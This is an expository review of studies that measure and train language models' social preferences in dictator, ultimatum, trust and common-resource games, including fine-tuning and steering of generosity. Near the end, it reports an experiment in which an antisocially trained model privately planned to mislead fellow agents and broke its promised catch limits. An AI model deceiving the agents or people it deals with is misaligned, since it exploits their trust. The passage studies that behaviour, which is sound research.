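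The exact estimates are unreliable. Eight of the nine values of β are above 1, which Fehr and Schmidt thought implausible. The choices in this game also can't determine α, β and λ separately. In the logit formula, the probability of an offer below half depends on (2β − 1)/λ, and the probability of an offer above half depends on (1 + 2α)/λ, so any values that keep these two ratios the same fit equally well. For OLMo 2, for example, the published estimates are α = 1.10, β = 3.68 and λ = 0.37, but α = 0, β = 1.49 and λ = 0.12 would predict the same offers.

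In Fehr and Schmidt's model, a dictator who usually gives half has a β above 0.5, which is higher than the human average of about 0.33 in Nunnari and Pozzi's meta-analysis.

These offers can't be used to estimate κ. Every division of a fixed pot gives the same average payoff over the two roles, so the Kantian term doesn't favour any offer over another. If money is worth less to a richer player, the term favours the equal split, but so does β. Cook and colleagues also told the models which role they had, and nothing in the instructions prompted them to consider the other one.

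Small changes in the assigned role had large effects. Llama 4 Scout recommended giving about 1 percent of the pot when Cook and colleagues asked it to advise the dictator, but gave about 45 percent when they told it to be the dictator. Mistral Small 3.1 and 3.2 also offered far more as players than they recommended as advisers.

Cook and colleagues then disguised the game as a currency trade. A trader holds a position worth $100,000 and may offer it to an institutional buyer at a discount. If the buyer declines, the trader still receives the full $100,000. The discount corresponds to the dictator's gift, so the arithmetic is the same. However, the models' offers moved towards zero, and both Llama 4 models stopped offering any discount.

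This shows that the models' generosity depends on context, but it could still be real. Someone who would share a windfall with a stranger might not give a bank a discount. Cook and colleagues designed the disguises to suggest greater social distance, which also makes people less generous in experiments. A model that gave the bank half the money would arguably be less like a person with stable social preferences than one that gave it nothing.

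They also changed the models' internal calculations directly, using what they call control vectors. They wrote pairs of prompts that were identical except for a few words, such as "rationally optimizing" in one and "fair and equitable" in the other. For each pair, they recorded the numbers that the model's layers computed for the two prompts and took the difference. They then added a multiple of this difference to the calculations while the model answered a new prompt.

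The pairs all described the currency trade, but the vectors also changed offers in the ordinary dictator game, moving them towards zero or towards half depending on the direction in which they were added. Even Gemma 3 made more equal offers when the vector was strong enough. The models therefore have some internal feature that affects generosity in more than one setting. This is better evidence of a general disposition than the offers alone, though it doesn't show that the models compare payoffs the way a utility function does.

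Other models also tend to give half, and they do so under different instructions. Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025), in *Benevolent Dictators?*, tested eight: DeepSeek-V3, Claude 3 Haiku, Grok 3 mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3 70B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mixtral 8x7B. They wrote ten neutral versions of the task and ran each ten times. They also varied the amount, the unit, and the system prompt, which is the standing instruction a developer gives a model before any user writes to it.

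Most models' offers centred on an equal split, while people in dictator games give away about 28 percent on average. When the models departed from half, they usually gave more. Qwen was the exception and kept the larger share more often than the others did. Short system prompts such as "You are a helpful assistant" generally changed little, but the longer ones that DeepSeek and xAI use for their own products made several models more generous.

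### Offers that can be refused

In the ultimatum game, a generous offer may also be meant to prevent a refusal. In *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) tested six models as proposers and responders, with amounts from $10 to $10,000. They varied whether the model played for itself or advised a person, and whether it faced a person or another AI. The table gives averages over all these conditions.

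| Model | Share offered | Lowest share accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% | 0.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 33.1% | 16.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1% | 10.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3% | 46.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9% | 36.3% |

Araujo and Uhlig distinguish three modes of play. In "Spock mode" a model maximizes its payoff by offering very little and accepting almost anything. In "human mode" it offers close to an equal split and refuses low offers. In "altruistic mode" it gives away much more than half. The same model can switch between modes. Llama 3.3 gave away more than 90 percent of the money when it played for itself against another AI, but recommended giving less than 10 percent when it advised a person facing an AI.

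Inequity aversion can't explain offers above half. They cost the proposer money and create an inequality, and under Fehr and Schmidt's model nobody refuses half, so offering more is unnecessary. An altruist would make them only if a were above 0.5. The models' stated reasons suggest that they overestimated the risk of refusal. Mistral, for example, recommended that a person keep $1 out of $10 and offer an AI $9 to make sure that the AI accepted. Araujo and Uhlig warn that such explanations don't reliably show what produced the offer. They think training models to be helpful and polite is a plausible cause, but their experiment doesn't test it.

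They also estimate how much money the models forgo as proposers by comparing each payoff with the most the proposer could have kept without being refused. They assume that an AI responder would accept whatever share the proposing model itself accepts on average in that situation, and that a human responder would accept at least 25 percent.

By this measure, GPT-5 mini playing for itself forgoes about 8 percent of the possible payoff against an AI and 60 percent against a person. Llama 3.3 forgoes 96 percent against an AI. Llama loses money because it gives nearly everything away, while GPT-5 mini offers people so little that, under the 25 percent assumption, they often refuse. Real people do not all share the same minimum, so a more realistic assumption could change the estimate for GPT-5 mini a good deal. But the estimate shows that even a model close to *Homo economicus* can lose money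 by misjudging the people it deals with.

Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026) compared the two games directly in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*. They queried ten models 150 times in each condition, using instructions from a field experiment in Northeast India. Selfishness, altruism and inequity aversion all imply that a proposer in the ultimatum game, whose offer can be refused, should offer at least as much as a dictator.

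Of the ten models, only GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 followed this pattern consistently, apart from one exception at the highest stakes. The other five, GPT-4, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Kimi K1.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, gave more as dictators than they offered when the other player could refuse. None of the utility functions discussed so far would produce this behavior, unless the player believed that larger offers were more likely to be refused. The result for GPT-4o suggests that the weights Lu and colleagues fitted to its choices in one set of games may describe it badly in another.

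DeepSeek-R1 came closest to textbook selfishness. It gave almost nothing as a dictator. As a proposer, it most often offered one rupee, though it frequently offered more, and its written reasoning covered how little it could offer without being refused.

Higher stakes did not have a consistent effect on the models' offers. In the Indian experiment, people offered a smaller share as the amount rose from 20 to 20,000 rupees. Among the ten models, only Gemini 1.5 Pro reduced its offers steadily. Araujo and Uhlig found that four of their six models offered less as the amount grew, while Gemma 3 offered more and GPT-5 mini did not change.

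### Recognized games and small changes of wording

A language model could make these choices without having anything like a preference. Ultimatum and dictator games appear in thousands of papers and textbooks, so a model may reproduce an answer it learned from those texts. Its offer would then reflect its training data rather than how it would treat someone in an unfamiliar situation.

Some of the explanations that Cook and colleagues collected suggest that models answered the dictator game as if it were the more famous ultimatum game. Phi 4 justified giving 40 percent by noting that "offers around 40-50% are commonly accepted". Gemma 3 gave next to nothing because it expected the other player to "accept something rather than nothing". Both arguments belong to the ultimatum game, since in the dictator game a refusal would have left the model with the whole pot. Cook and colleagues report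 that disguising the game as a currency trade seemed to work partly because it stopped the models from drawing on the literature about these games.

The models do not simply repeat the published results. If they did, their offers should look more like people's. Most of Einwiller and colleagues' models give half in the dictator game, not the 28 percent that people give on average, and no model in the August 2026 benchmark matched human giving. Araujo and Uhlig read their models' explanations for signs of copying and concluded that it played little or no role. Their models often used terms from game theory, but sometimes wrongly, as when they called an overgenerous offer a Nash equilibrium. Familiarity with the literature probably affects how a model approaches a game without determining its answer.

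Another worry is that GPT-4o's answers change with the wording of the instructions, even when the payoffs stay the same. Lu and colleagues' main experiment used instructions adapted for a language model. When they gave GPT-4o the exact instructions the human subjects received, it still cooperated a great deal, but it now also kept cooperating after the other player had defected. Inequity aversion rules out cooperating with a defector, so explaining these choices would require a different profile, with more altruism or more Kantian morality.

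Einwiller and colleagues found that Gemini 2.0 Flash was far more generous when the instructions gave the amount in "BTC" than in "Bitcoin", although the two mean the same thing. When Polachek and colleagues added a sentence asking models to decide as a person would, most models raised their offers, including many that were already offering more than people do.

Human choices also depend on wording. In the experiment by Alger and Rivero-Wildemauwe, describing the same decision as a sale made people more selfish. Their preferences may reasonably change in this case, because people can infer from the word "sale" what the situation is and which norms apply. Switching between "Bitcoin" and "BTC" adds no such information. When that switch changes a model's choices, a weight estimated from one wording depends partly on an arbitrary choice of words.

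DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3 Haiku were less fragile, staying close to an equal split across nearly all of Einwiller and colleagues' variations. Their behaviour is therefore predictable in this game, but a strong dislike of inequality and a fixed habit of dividing by two would produce the same stability.

### Do measured preferences predict play?

A habit and a preference lead to different predictions in a new situation. Someone who cares about another person's payoff should show it both when choosing between two fixed allocations and when deciding how much to put into a common pool. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, tested this in October 2026 with Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.8 27B and Meta's Muse Glimmer 30B, the last of which was released in August 2026. There are still few results for models this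 recent, and these three are much smaller than the largest commercial systems.

Each model first completed 15 elicitation tasks, in which it chose between outcomes for itself, another party and the environment. It then played three games with a scripted partner, and the instructions told it what rule the partner followed. The first was a public goods game. In the second, the players risked losing part of their money if their combined contributions were too low. In the third, they drew on a shared resource that could collapse.

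Abels and colleagues combine altruism (a), a weight on the environment, and a weight on the gap between the two payoffs that is the same whether the agent is ahead or behind. They include no Kantian term, so the study provides no evidence about κ.

The main innovation of Abels and colleagues is to estimate a model's preferences together with several kinds of mistake. A model that contributes little may give little weight to its partner's payoff, but it may also fail to plan beyond the current round, discount later rounds too heavily, repeat its previous move out of habit, or occasionally choose at random. Estimating these tendencies separately makes it less likely that poor planning will be mistaken for selfishness. In the method used for van Leeuwen and Alger's subjects, a single noise parameter, λ, accounts for everything the utility function leaves out.

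The two sets of estimates differed when the models had no instructions about what to value. In the elicitation tasks, all three models put roughly equal weight on their own and the other's payoff (an a of about 0.5). In the games, a was close to zero. The weight on the environment was high in the elicitation tasks and mostly much lower in the games. The weight on inequality was near zero in both.

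If we ignore the environment, an agent with a = 0.5 should contribute everything in the public goods game, because it cares only about the total, which every contribution raises. An agent with a = 0 should contribute nothing in the final round.

Abels and colleagues therefore used the elicited weights to predict play in final rounds, where failing to plan ahead can't affect the result. In every game, all three models earned more for themselves than the weights predicted. The gap was largest for Muse Glimmer and Qwen in the public goods game, where they kept most of the gains and left their partner with little. Gemma's gap was smaller. In the other two games the partners often did fairly well, but this is no evidence of concern for them, since avoiding a shared loss or preserving the resource also increased the model's own earnings.

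It is unclear why the models were more generous in the elicitation tasks. A list of allocations is plainly a question about generosity, and training may have taught the models which answer people approve of. They may instead treat a game with rounds and a partner as a problem to solve. We can't tell from the other studies, because they used different models and tasks. But those studies give a reason not to infer how an agent will behave in a market or a negotiation from how it divides a hypothetical $10.

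People are not perfectly consistent either, but in Blanco and colleagues' study, participants' individual errors largely evened out across the group. The three language models' errors in own payoff all went in the same direction, so averaging over many runs would not remove them.

Abels and colleagues report, however, that estimates from one game kept some predictive value in the other two, even though the games had different rules, so the models' play was not arbitrary. Fairly stable strategic tendencies that the elicitation tasks failed to capture would explain this. A model could have such tendencies without wanting anything. For someone deciding whether to let a model negotiate or set prices, it may be enough that the tendencies carry over from one strategic situation to another.

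When Abels and colleagues told the models what to value, the estimated weights broadly followed the instructions in both the games and the elicitation tasks, with correlations between 0.83 and 0.92. But models told to care only about the environment had an average environmental weight of 0.42 in the game with a shared resource, compared with 0.88 in the public goods game and 0.99 in the game with a risk of loss.

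## Training a chosen preference into an AI agent

A developer can try to give an agent a particular preference profile by describing it in the prompt. In the study by Abels and colleagues, the estimated weights broadly matched such descriptions, though much less well for GPT-4o. Researchers have also developed three methods that change the agent itself.

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries out actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and gradually comes to favor the actions that earn more. The developer can add a social term to the reward, such as a penalty for being ahead of others. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer works out what an agent with the chosen utility function would do in many situations and trains a language model to reproduce those choices. Steering adds numbers to a trained model's internal calculations while it responds, without changing the model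 itself.

### Why a prompt was not enough for GPT-4o

Lu and colleagues tried prompting before training. One prompt told GPT-4o to act as a purely self-interested participant and earn as many points as possible. Another told it to balance its own points against whether its action would lead to good outcomes if the other participant did the same. The table gives averages over the six versions of each game.

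| Choice | No preference described | Told to be selfish | Told to universalize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate first in the dilemma | 97% | 66% | 99% |
| Return cooperation | 98% | 100% | 99% |
| Cooperate with a defector | 2% | 34% | 0% |
| Give back in the trust game | 95% | 97% | 99% |
| Accept the unequal split | 92% | 95% | 52% |

A selfish second mover never returns cooperation, because defecting always earns more. But when told to be selfish, GPT-4o returned it every time and also began to cooperate with defectors. With the Kantian prompt, GPT-4o refused the 80-20 split 96 percent of the time, although refusing makes both players poorer and universalization gives no reason to do it. The phrase "good outcomes" may have suggested fairness more than universalization.

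These prompts were short and gave GPT-4o neither a utility function nor a procedure for applying one. The model had to answer in a fixed format without writing out its reasoning. Lu and colleagues accept that longer instructions might produce the right choices, but argue that this would amount to writing the decision rule into each prompt. They wanted an agent that would apply the same preferences in a new game without new instructions.

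### Social terms in the reward

Reinforcement learning offered an earlier way to do this. In 2018, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues added Fehr and Schmidt's two terms to the rewards of agents that learned by trial and error, in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*. Their agents moved around a simulated landscape and collected apples over many steps. An agent might earn its apples at a different moment from the others, so comparing rewards at a single step would make little sense. Hughes and colleagues therefore compared running totals in which older rewards count for less. If r is the reward an agent has just received and d is a number below 1, the total e changes at each step according to

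new e = d × old e + r.

Agent i then learns from the reward

rᵢ − α/(n − 1) × Σ max(eⱼ − eᵢ, 0) − β/(n − 1) × Σ max(eᵢ − eⱼ, 0),

where both sums run over the other agents. This is the formula from the section on inequity aversion, with recent earnings in place of final payoffs.

In one of their games, apples grew only if somebody left the orchard to clean a polluted river, and cleaning earned no reward. Selfish agents learned not to clean. The benefit of a clean river comes later and goes to everyone, so an agent that learns only from its own apples has trouble connecting that benefit to the cleaning. Agents with aheadness aversion learned to clean, because they received an immediate penalty for collecting apples while others earned less.

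In the other game, apples stopped growing back if the agents picked too many. Behindness aversion helped there because agents with this aversion fined those who took too much. The two weights therefore promoted cooperation in different ways, much as they do in public goods games with and without punishment.

In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) used reinforcement learning to train a small language model as it played a repeated prisoner's dilemma. They tried two moral rewards. The first was a fixed penalty whenever the model defected against a player who had cooperated in the previous round, and zero otherwise. The second was the sum of both players' payoffs, which in the notation used here gives the model the preferences of an altruist with a = 0.5. Neither reward includes inequity aversion or a Kantian term.

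Each reward made models play more morally by its own standard. Both could also make a model abandon a selfish strategy it had learned earlier, and some of the strategies carried over to other simple two-player games. One limit of such designs is that a reward may refer to a particular move in a particular game, as the first one does. A developer who wants the same principle in a negotiation then has to decide what counts as defecting there.

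### Fine-tuning on computed choices

Lu and colleagues built on this work but replaced the reward with worked examples. They trained two versions of GPT-4o, a "rational" agent with κ = 0 and a "moral" agent with κ = 0.5. Both had α = β = 0. They used only sequential prisoner's dilemmas as training examples, which let them test whether the preferences carried over to the trust and ultimatum games.

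They made the examples in five steps:

1. They generated sets of whole-number payoffs between 0 and 100, with T > R > P > S.
2. They gave both agents the same fixed beliefs about the other player: a 33 percent chance of cooperating first, 28 percent of returning cooperation, and 11 percent of cooperating with a defector. These were the average guesses of van Leeuwen and Alger's human subjects.
3. For each set of payoffs, they computed the plan with the highest utility for the rational or the moral agent.
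4. They looked for cases in which that plan differed from what rival types, such as altruists and inequity-averse players, would choose. Of the 400 examples for each agent, 320 passed this filter, and the other 80 were a random selection.
5. They wrote each case as a short dialogue. It contained a description of the agent's goals, the game, and a model answer with the full calculation and the chosen plan.

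In one example, T = 90, R = 81, P = 38 and S = 34. In the rational agent's model answer, a second mover earns more by defecting, whether the first mover cooperated or defected. Cooperating first is worth 0.28 × 81 + 0.72 × 34, or 47.16 points, and defecting first is worth 0.11 × 90 + 0.89 × 38, or 43.72, so the plan is to cooperate as first mover and defect as second mover. The moral agent's model answer also includes what each plan would earn if both players followed it, and gives this the same weight as the plan's expected earnings.

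OpenAI's fine-tuning service then adjusted GPT-4o's parameters to make these answers more likely. Lu and colleagues had the two trained agents play the same 18 games as before, 50 times each, and estimated their preference weights from the choices.

| | α | β | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o before training | 0.04 | 0.61 | 0.05 |
| Rational agent: target | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rational agent: measured | −0.03 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
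| Moral agent: target | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Moral agent: measured | −0.01 | 0.44 | 0.41 |

The moral agent's Kantian weight, κ, came close to its target, but training removed only about a quarter of GPT-4o's aheadness aversion, so the agent has a mixture of the new preference and the old one. The rational agent lost more of its aheadness aversion but gained an unintended Kantian weight.

### What the trained agents did

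The agents' choices show where the training worked.

| Choice | Rational agent | Moral agent |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate first in the dilemma | 100% | 98% |
| Return cooperation | 0% | 89% |
| Cooperate with a defector | 0% | 6% |
| Invest in the trust game | 100% | 99% |
| Give back | 55% | 88% |
| Propose the equal split | 100% | 100% |
| Accept the unequal split | 56% | 49% |

As second mover in the dilemma, the rational agent went from nearly always returning cooperation to never returning it, as self-interest requires. Its first moves were much less rational. A selfish player should cooperate first in only one of the six test dilemmas under the beliefs used in training, and in none under the agent's own stated beliefs. In the running example, cooperating first is worth about 36 points under the agent's stated beliefs, and defecting first is worth about 56.

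Lu and colleagues suspect that the filter caused this. A selfish player and one with behindness aversion often both plan to defect at every point, so the filter favoured cases in which a selfish player cooperates first. The agent seems to have learned from this skewed set of examples to cooperate first whatever the payoffs. This habit could also explain its κ of 0.17. If both players cooperated as first mover and defected as second mover, each would average 50 points in the running example, against 25 if both always defected. A utility function with a positive κ can therefore fit the agent's habit.

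The moral agent responded to payoffs in a way that untrained GPT-4o had not. In the dilemma with R = 45, where exploitation yields the larger total payoff, it returned cooperation 32 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent for untrained GPT-4o. In the other five dilemmas, it returned cooperation every time.

However, κ alone can't explain the moral agent's choices even in the dilemmas. When T = 90, R = 55, P = 20 and S = 10, mutual cooperation gives the two players only slightly more on average than exploitation does. Given the agent's stated belief that 90 percent of others would cooperate first, it would need a κ of about 0.76 to return cooperation. The agent returned cooperation every time, presumably because it still had much of GPT-4o's aversion to being ahead.

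The trust game contains a clearer failure. In two versions, R is 50 and P is 30. A second mover who keeps the money gets 80 and leaves 20 in the first version, and gets 90 and leaves 10 in the second. In both versions, giving back and keeping produce the same average payoff over the two roles, so the Kantian term favors neither choice. The β needed to give back is also the same. For any values of β and κ, the second mover should therefore give back in both versions or in neither. The moral agent gave back 30 percent of the time in the first and 100 percent in the second.

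The agents fit their targets worst in the ultimatum game, which was further from the training examples. A player with κ = 0.5 and no inequity aversion should accept every unequal split, because refusing leaves both players with 10. The moral agent refused about half of them. It refused a 60-40 split a third of the time, giving up 30 points to remove a gap of 20. A player would need strong behindness aversion to do that, but the agent's measured α is about zero.

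Its equal proposals are easier to explain. The Kantian term doesn't favour either split, and the agent expected many refusals, so offering half was also the selfish choice under its stated beliefs.

The rational agent refused almost as often, and always refused the 85-15 split. Since untrained GPT-4o accepted 92 percent of unequal splits, the training seems to have made both agents more likely to refuse, whichever preference it was meant to install. The cause is unclear, but the training and test games shared some neutral labels for moves, such as NORTH and EAST, so the agents may have carried over habits about labels as well as payoffs.

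The moral agent did better in a robustness check in which Lu and colleagues left out cues about the agent's identity. In the dilemma with R = 45, it chose exactly the plan that Kantian theory prescribes, which is to defect first, defect against a cooperator, and cooperate with a defector. It also accepted 86 percent of unequal splits instead of 49 percent. The rational agent improved too, and gave back in 9 percent of trust games instead of 55 percent.

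Lu and colleagues conclude that identity cues made little difference, but the cues had a large effect on these choices. If such cues can change a trained agent this much, its preferences still depend on the prompt after fine-tuning.

### Driverless cars and safety tests

Lu and colleagues also tested the agents on dilemmas that have no payoff table, taken from a study by Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan. In these dilemmas, a driverless car can either stay on course and kill pedestrians or swerve and kill its passengers. The models often refused to answer at first, so the researchers told them that the situation was hypothetical and nobody would be harmed. The researchers also had the agents set prices in a market, which a later section covers.

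With one passenger and ten pedestrians, untrained GPT-4o and both trained agents called swerving the moral choice every time, compared with 74 to 79 percent of people, so this part of the test can't distinguish the preferences. In a second part, the agent was placed in the car with either a family member or a coworker and rated how likely it was to buy each kind of car, from 0 to 100.

| | Car that saves the most lives: family / coworker | Car that protects its passengers: family / coworker |
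|---|---|---|
| People | 27 / 37 | 46 / 41 |
| Untrained GPT-4o | 66 / 71 | 14 / 21 |
| Rational agent | 20 / 88 | 0 / 1 |
| Moral agent | 66 / 67 | 7 / 2 |

Lu and colleagues take these answers as evidence that the trained preferences carried over. They attribute the rational agent's drop from 88 to 20 to self-interest when the personal stakes are higher, and the moral agent's steady answers to a rule that applies equally to everyone.

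The first interpretation is hard to accept. The agent would die in the swerving car whoever sat next to it, so a selfish buyer should prefer the protective car in both cases. The rational agent gave that car a rating of almost zero. Its average of 20 is also odd, because the answers are spread so widely that about a fifth of them must have been 100 and the rest 0.

The moral agent's answers fit a Kantian rule, but they are close to those GPT-4o gave before this training, especially about the car that saves the most lives. GPT-4o's existing training against harmful answers could explain most of them even if κ contributed nothing. It is also unclear how the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma would translate into deaths, so the theory makes no exact prediction to test.

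The last tests checked whether training on economic games had made the model less safe. On StrongREJECT, which measures resistance to prompts meant to get around a model's safety rules, the fine-tuned model scored 0.84, against 0.22 for untrained GPT-4o. On XSTest, which checks whether a model answers harmless requests that sound dangerous, it scored 0.96, against 0.92 for a version of GPT-4o prompted to reason step by step. It answered 97 percent of questions correctly on BBQ, a test of social stereotypes. Its accuracy on short factual questions hardly changed.

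These results suggest that the training did no obvious harm. They give little evidence about which preference is safer, because Lu and colleagues do not specify whether the rational or the moral agent took the tests. The study also had no comparison model fine-tuned on step-by-step calculations without social content, so practice at reasoning before answering might have produced the same gains.

### Steering a model towards generosity

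Fine-tuning changes a model permanently, while steering can be switched on or off, or reversed. Cook and colleagues had already used steering to change offers in dictator games. In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to find which parts of the internal activity of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B produce such changes.

They began with two prompts for the dictator game that differed in a single word, calling the model either a "generous" or a "selfish" decision maker. The model gave away 49.1 percent of the money with the "generous" prompt, 22.1 percent with the "selfish" prompt, and 46.4 percent with a neutral prompt.

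Zhang and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to compare the model's activity under the two prompts. These networks rewrite a model's internal activity as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. The features are often easier to interpret than the raw activity. For example, one feature makes words such as "split" and "50" more likely.

Zhang and colleagues kept features whose link to generosity or selfishness had the same direction in all nine versions of the prompts. They then selected the 2,048 with the strongest links, or 0.024 percent of all features.

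Next they tested whether these features cause the choices. They ran the generous prompt but set selected features to their values under the selfish prompt. They had classified 328 of the 2,048 features as linked to reasoning, because these were relatively active on separate multi-step tasks, such as school mathematics problems. Changing these features reduced giving by 10.3 percentage points. Changing another 327, which they had linked to quick judgements such as whether a film review is positive, reduced it by only 1.0 point. Changing a random sample of the same size from the 1,393 unclassified features reduced it by 0.6 points.

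Zhang and colleagues then combined the differences in the 655 classified features between the two prompts into a steering vector, a list of numbers to add to the model's activity. With a neutral prompt, adding the vector moved offers in the dictator game towards half, and subtracting it moved them towards zero. They also tested the vector in games they had not used to build it. In the trust game, the average investment rose from 16.4 to 43.2 percent of the endowment when they added the vector, and fell to 2.8 percent when they subtracted it. Contributions to a public good and offers in the ultimatum game also rose when they added the vector and fell when they subtracted it.

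The effect therefore carries over to new games, but the vector seems to represent something closer to a norm of equal division than to pure altruism. Adding it also raised the lowest offer that the model would accept in the ultimatum game, and an altruist never refuses money that would benefit both players. Investments in the trust game can't distinguish the two motives, since they may also reflect an expectation of getting money back.

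The results could also mean that the vector only makes the model give larger numbers, because the larger number was the fairer or more generous answer in all these games. Steering hardly changed the answers to three arithmetic puzzles, but this is only weak evidence against that explanation because the puzzles have correct answers.

Steering changed behavior more consistently across games than Lu and colleagues' fine-tuning did, but gave less control over what changed. A developer can use steering to increase or decrease generosity, but can't specify κ = 0.5 and β = 0. Steering also requires access to the model's internal activity, which companies that offer a model only through an online service usually don't provide.

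### Training on descriptions of other people

An agent's cooperation depends on its beliefs as well as its preferences, and training can change both. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) trained copies of the model Qwen3-32B on two sets of invented articles, reports and forum threads about how people use AI assistants. Both sets covered the same tasks and settings, but the users mostly wanted to help others in one set and to exploit them in the other. Neither set specified a utility function or showed the model how to play a game.

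In a trust game, the model could send up to $10 to another player, who received three times the amount sent and could return some of it. When they had no record of the other player's behaviour, the prosocial models expected more money back than the antisocial ones and sent more to people.

The researchers then showed the models a record of ten exchanges in which the other player had returned little. The antisocial models sent an average of $0.08 to a person with this record, but $7.19 when a random device with the same record decided how much to return. The possible payoffs were the same in both cases, so no fixed α, β or κ can explain the difference. This difference resembles Blount's finding that people demand more from a human proposer than from a device. The gap was smaller in a second model, OLMo 3.1, whose antisocial version sent $1.50 to the person and $3.50 to the device.

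Beliefs about repayment only partly explain the effects of the training, which also changed behaviour that had little to do with repayment. The prosocial models gave more on average to AI users in a dictator game, although the antisocial models' results varied a lot between training runs. The antisocial models saw bad intentions in 78 percent of harmless requests, yet helped more with malicious requests than the original model did.

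The effects were largest in a shared fishery. Five agents fished a lake that held 100 tons of fish, and the remaining stock doubled each month up to that limit. If each caught 10 tons a month, the lake would recover fully. Groups of five copies of the original model did this for all 12 months of the simulation.

| Group | Runs that lasted 12 months | Average duration |
|---|---|---|
| Five original models | 5 of 5 | 12.0 months |
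| Four original, one prosocial | 14 of 15 | 11.7 months |
| Four original, one antisocial | 0 of 15 | 3.7 months |
| Five prosocial models | 6 of 15 | 9.3 months |
| Five antisocial models | 0 of 15 | 1.1 months |

A single antisocial agent caught an average of 23.3 tons in the first month, and in every run it planned in its private notes to mislead the others. In the months after it promised a limit, it exceeded that limit 82 percent of the time.

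Kumar and colleagues checked whether the models had simply absorbed stories about badly behaved AI. Training on documents about misaligned AI produced different beliefs and less deception, and 5 of 15 mixed groups survived. Antisocial documents changed stated beliefs even at 1 percent of the training text. Developers could therefore unintentionally shift a model's expectations about people by including many reports of misuse in its training data.

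Prosocial training did not have the opposite effects. Prosocial models sent more money in the trust game, but groups of five ran out of fish more often than groups of the original model. To sustain the lake, agents must work out a safe catch and keep to it, and a favourable view of other people doesn't teach them how. Generosity in a two-player game is therefore a poor guide to how well an agent will manage a shared resource, so a developer would need to test it on that task.

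## How each preference fares among selfish players

A developer who gives an agent a cooperative preference also has to consider how the agent will do against players who don't share it. Alger and Weibull studied a similar question about people in their paper on *Homo moralis*. They assumed that people who earn a higher material payoff pass their preferences on to more others, as parents or as examples, and found that which preferences survive depends on who meets whom.

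### When morality pays

Suppose nearly everyone in a large population has the same preferences, but a few people, called mutants, have different ones. People meet in pairs. Assortativity (r) measures how much more likely a mutant is than anyone else to meet a mutant. It is 0 when people meet at random and 1 when each type meets only its own kind.

Alger and Weibull expect r to be above zero whenever two people may have acquired their preferences from the same source, such as a parent or a shared culture. For example, if each child copies one parent at random, a child with a rare preference shares it with a given sibling half the time, so r is 1/2 between siblings.

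Let x be the strategy of the common type and z the strategy of the mutants. When mutants are very rare, r is simply the probability that a mutant meets another mutant, so a mutant earns on average

(1 − r) × π(z, x) + r × π(z, z).

This is the utility function of *Homo moralis* with κ = r. If the common type has exactly these preferences, it already plays the strategy x that maximizes this expression. The maximum is π(x, x), the common type's own payoff, so mutants who do something else earn less and disappear.

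The simultaneous dilemma of the running example (T = 90, R = 65, P = 25, S = 10) illustrates this when r = 1/3. If everyone is selfish, they all defect and earn 25. A rare mutant who always cooperates meets another cooperator one third of the time and earns 65, and otherwise earns 10. That averages 28.3, so cooperation spreads. If the common type is instead *Homo moralis* with κ = 1/3, everyone cooperates half the time and earns 47.5 on average. A rare mutant who always defects would average 46.7, as would one who always cooperates, so neither can spread.

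By the same argument, random matching favours *Homo economicus*, because κ = r = 0. If r is positive, selfish players generally lose out to mutants with some morality. But if nobody's payoff depends on what others do, selfishness survives whatever r is, because there is nothing to gain from cooperating.

### What the theorem assumes

The theorem assumes that players know how common each type is but can't tell which type they are facing. It also assumes that everyone of the same type uses the same strategy, and that each strategy is a best response given the mix of types. A preference counts as stable only if its holders earn strictly more than a small enough group of mutants in every such equilibrium. Mutants who would behave just like *Homo moralis* for other reasons needn't earn less, so Alger and Weibull exclude them from the theorem.

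In many games these lookalikes include altruists. *Evolutionarily stable preferences* (Alger, 2023) gives an example where altruists do worse. Two hunters each choose between a hare, which is worth 1 whatever the other does, and a stag, which is worth 3 to each if both hunt it and nothing to a lone hunter. Let r be 1/2. If everyone is *Homo moralis* with κ = 1/2, the only equilibrium is that both always hunt the stag. Altruists who give the other's payoff half the weight of their own have an additional equilibrium in which each hunts the stag only 22 percent of the time. In that equilibrium they earn 0.93 on average, less than the 1 they would earn by always hunting hares, and mutants who always hunt the stag easily outperform them.

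*Homo Moralis and Regular Altruists* challenges this ranking. It gives a counterexample to the theorem as published in 2013 and a way to repair it. It also reports that the result fails if players can settle on mixed equilibria, or on asymmetric ones, in which two players of the same type do different things. With mixed equilibria, it finds that any stable preference must lead to the same behaviour as a form of altruism. The case for κ in particular is therefore weaker than the general case that assortativity favours cooperation.

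### When others can see what you want

If players can see each other's preferences, a preference can raise its holder's payoff by changing what the other player does. This can favour spite, a negative weight on the other player's payoff.

Alger's example is a lake that two people fish. A fisher who puts in effort x while the other puts in y earns (10 − y/2) × x − x². Two selfish fishers each choose an effort of 4 and earn 16. Suppose instead that one of them is spiteful and subtracts half of the other's payoff from their own when judging an outcome. The spiteful fisher chooses 4.52. The selfish one sees that the other is spiteful and cuts back to 3.87. The spiteful fisher then earns 16.02 and the selfish one about 15.

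This tiny gain is enough for spite to spread while it is rare. Once spite is common, it is bad for everyone, since two spiteful fishers earn only 14.8 each. Among preferences that put a weight of 1 on one's own payoff and some fixed weight on the other's, the stable weight on the other's payoff in this game is −0.2.

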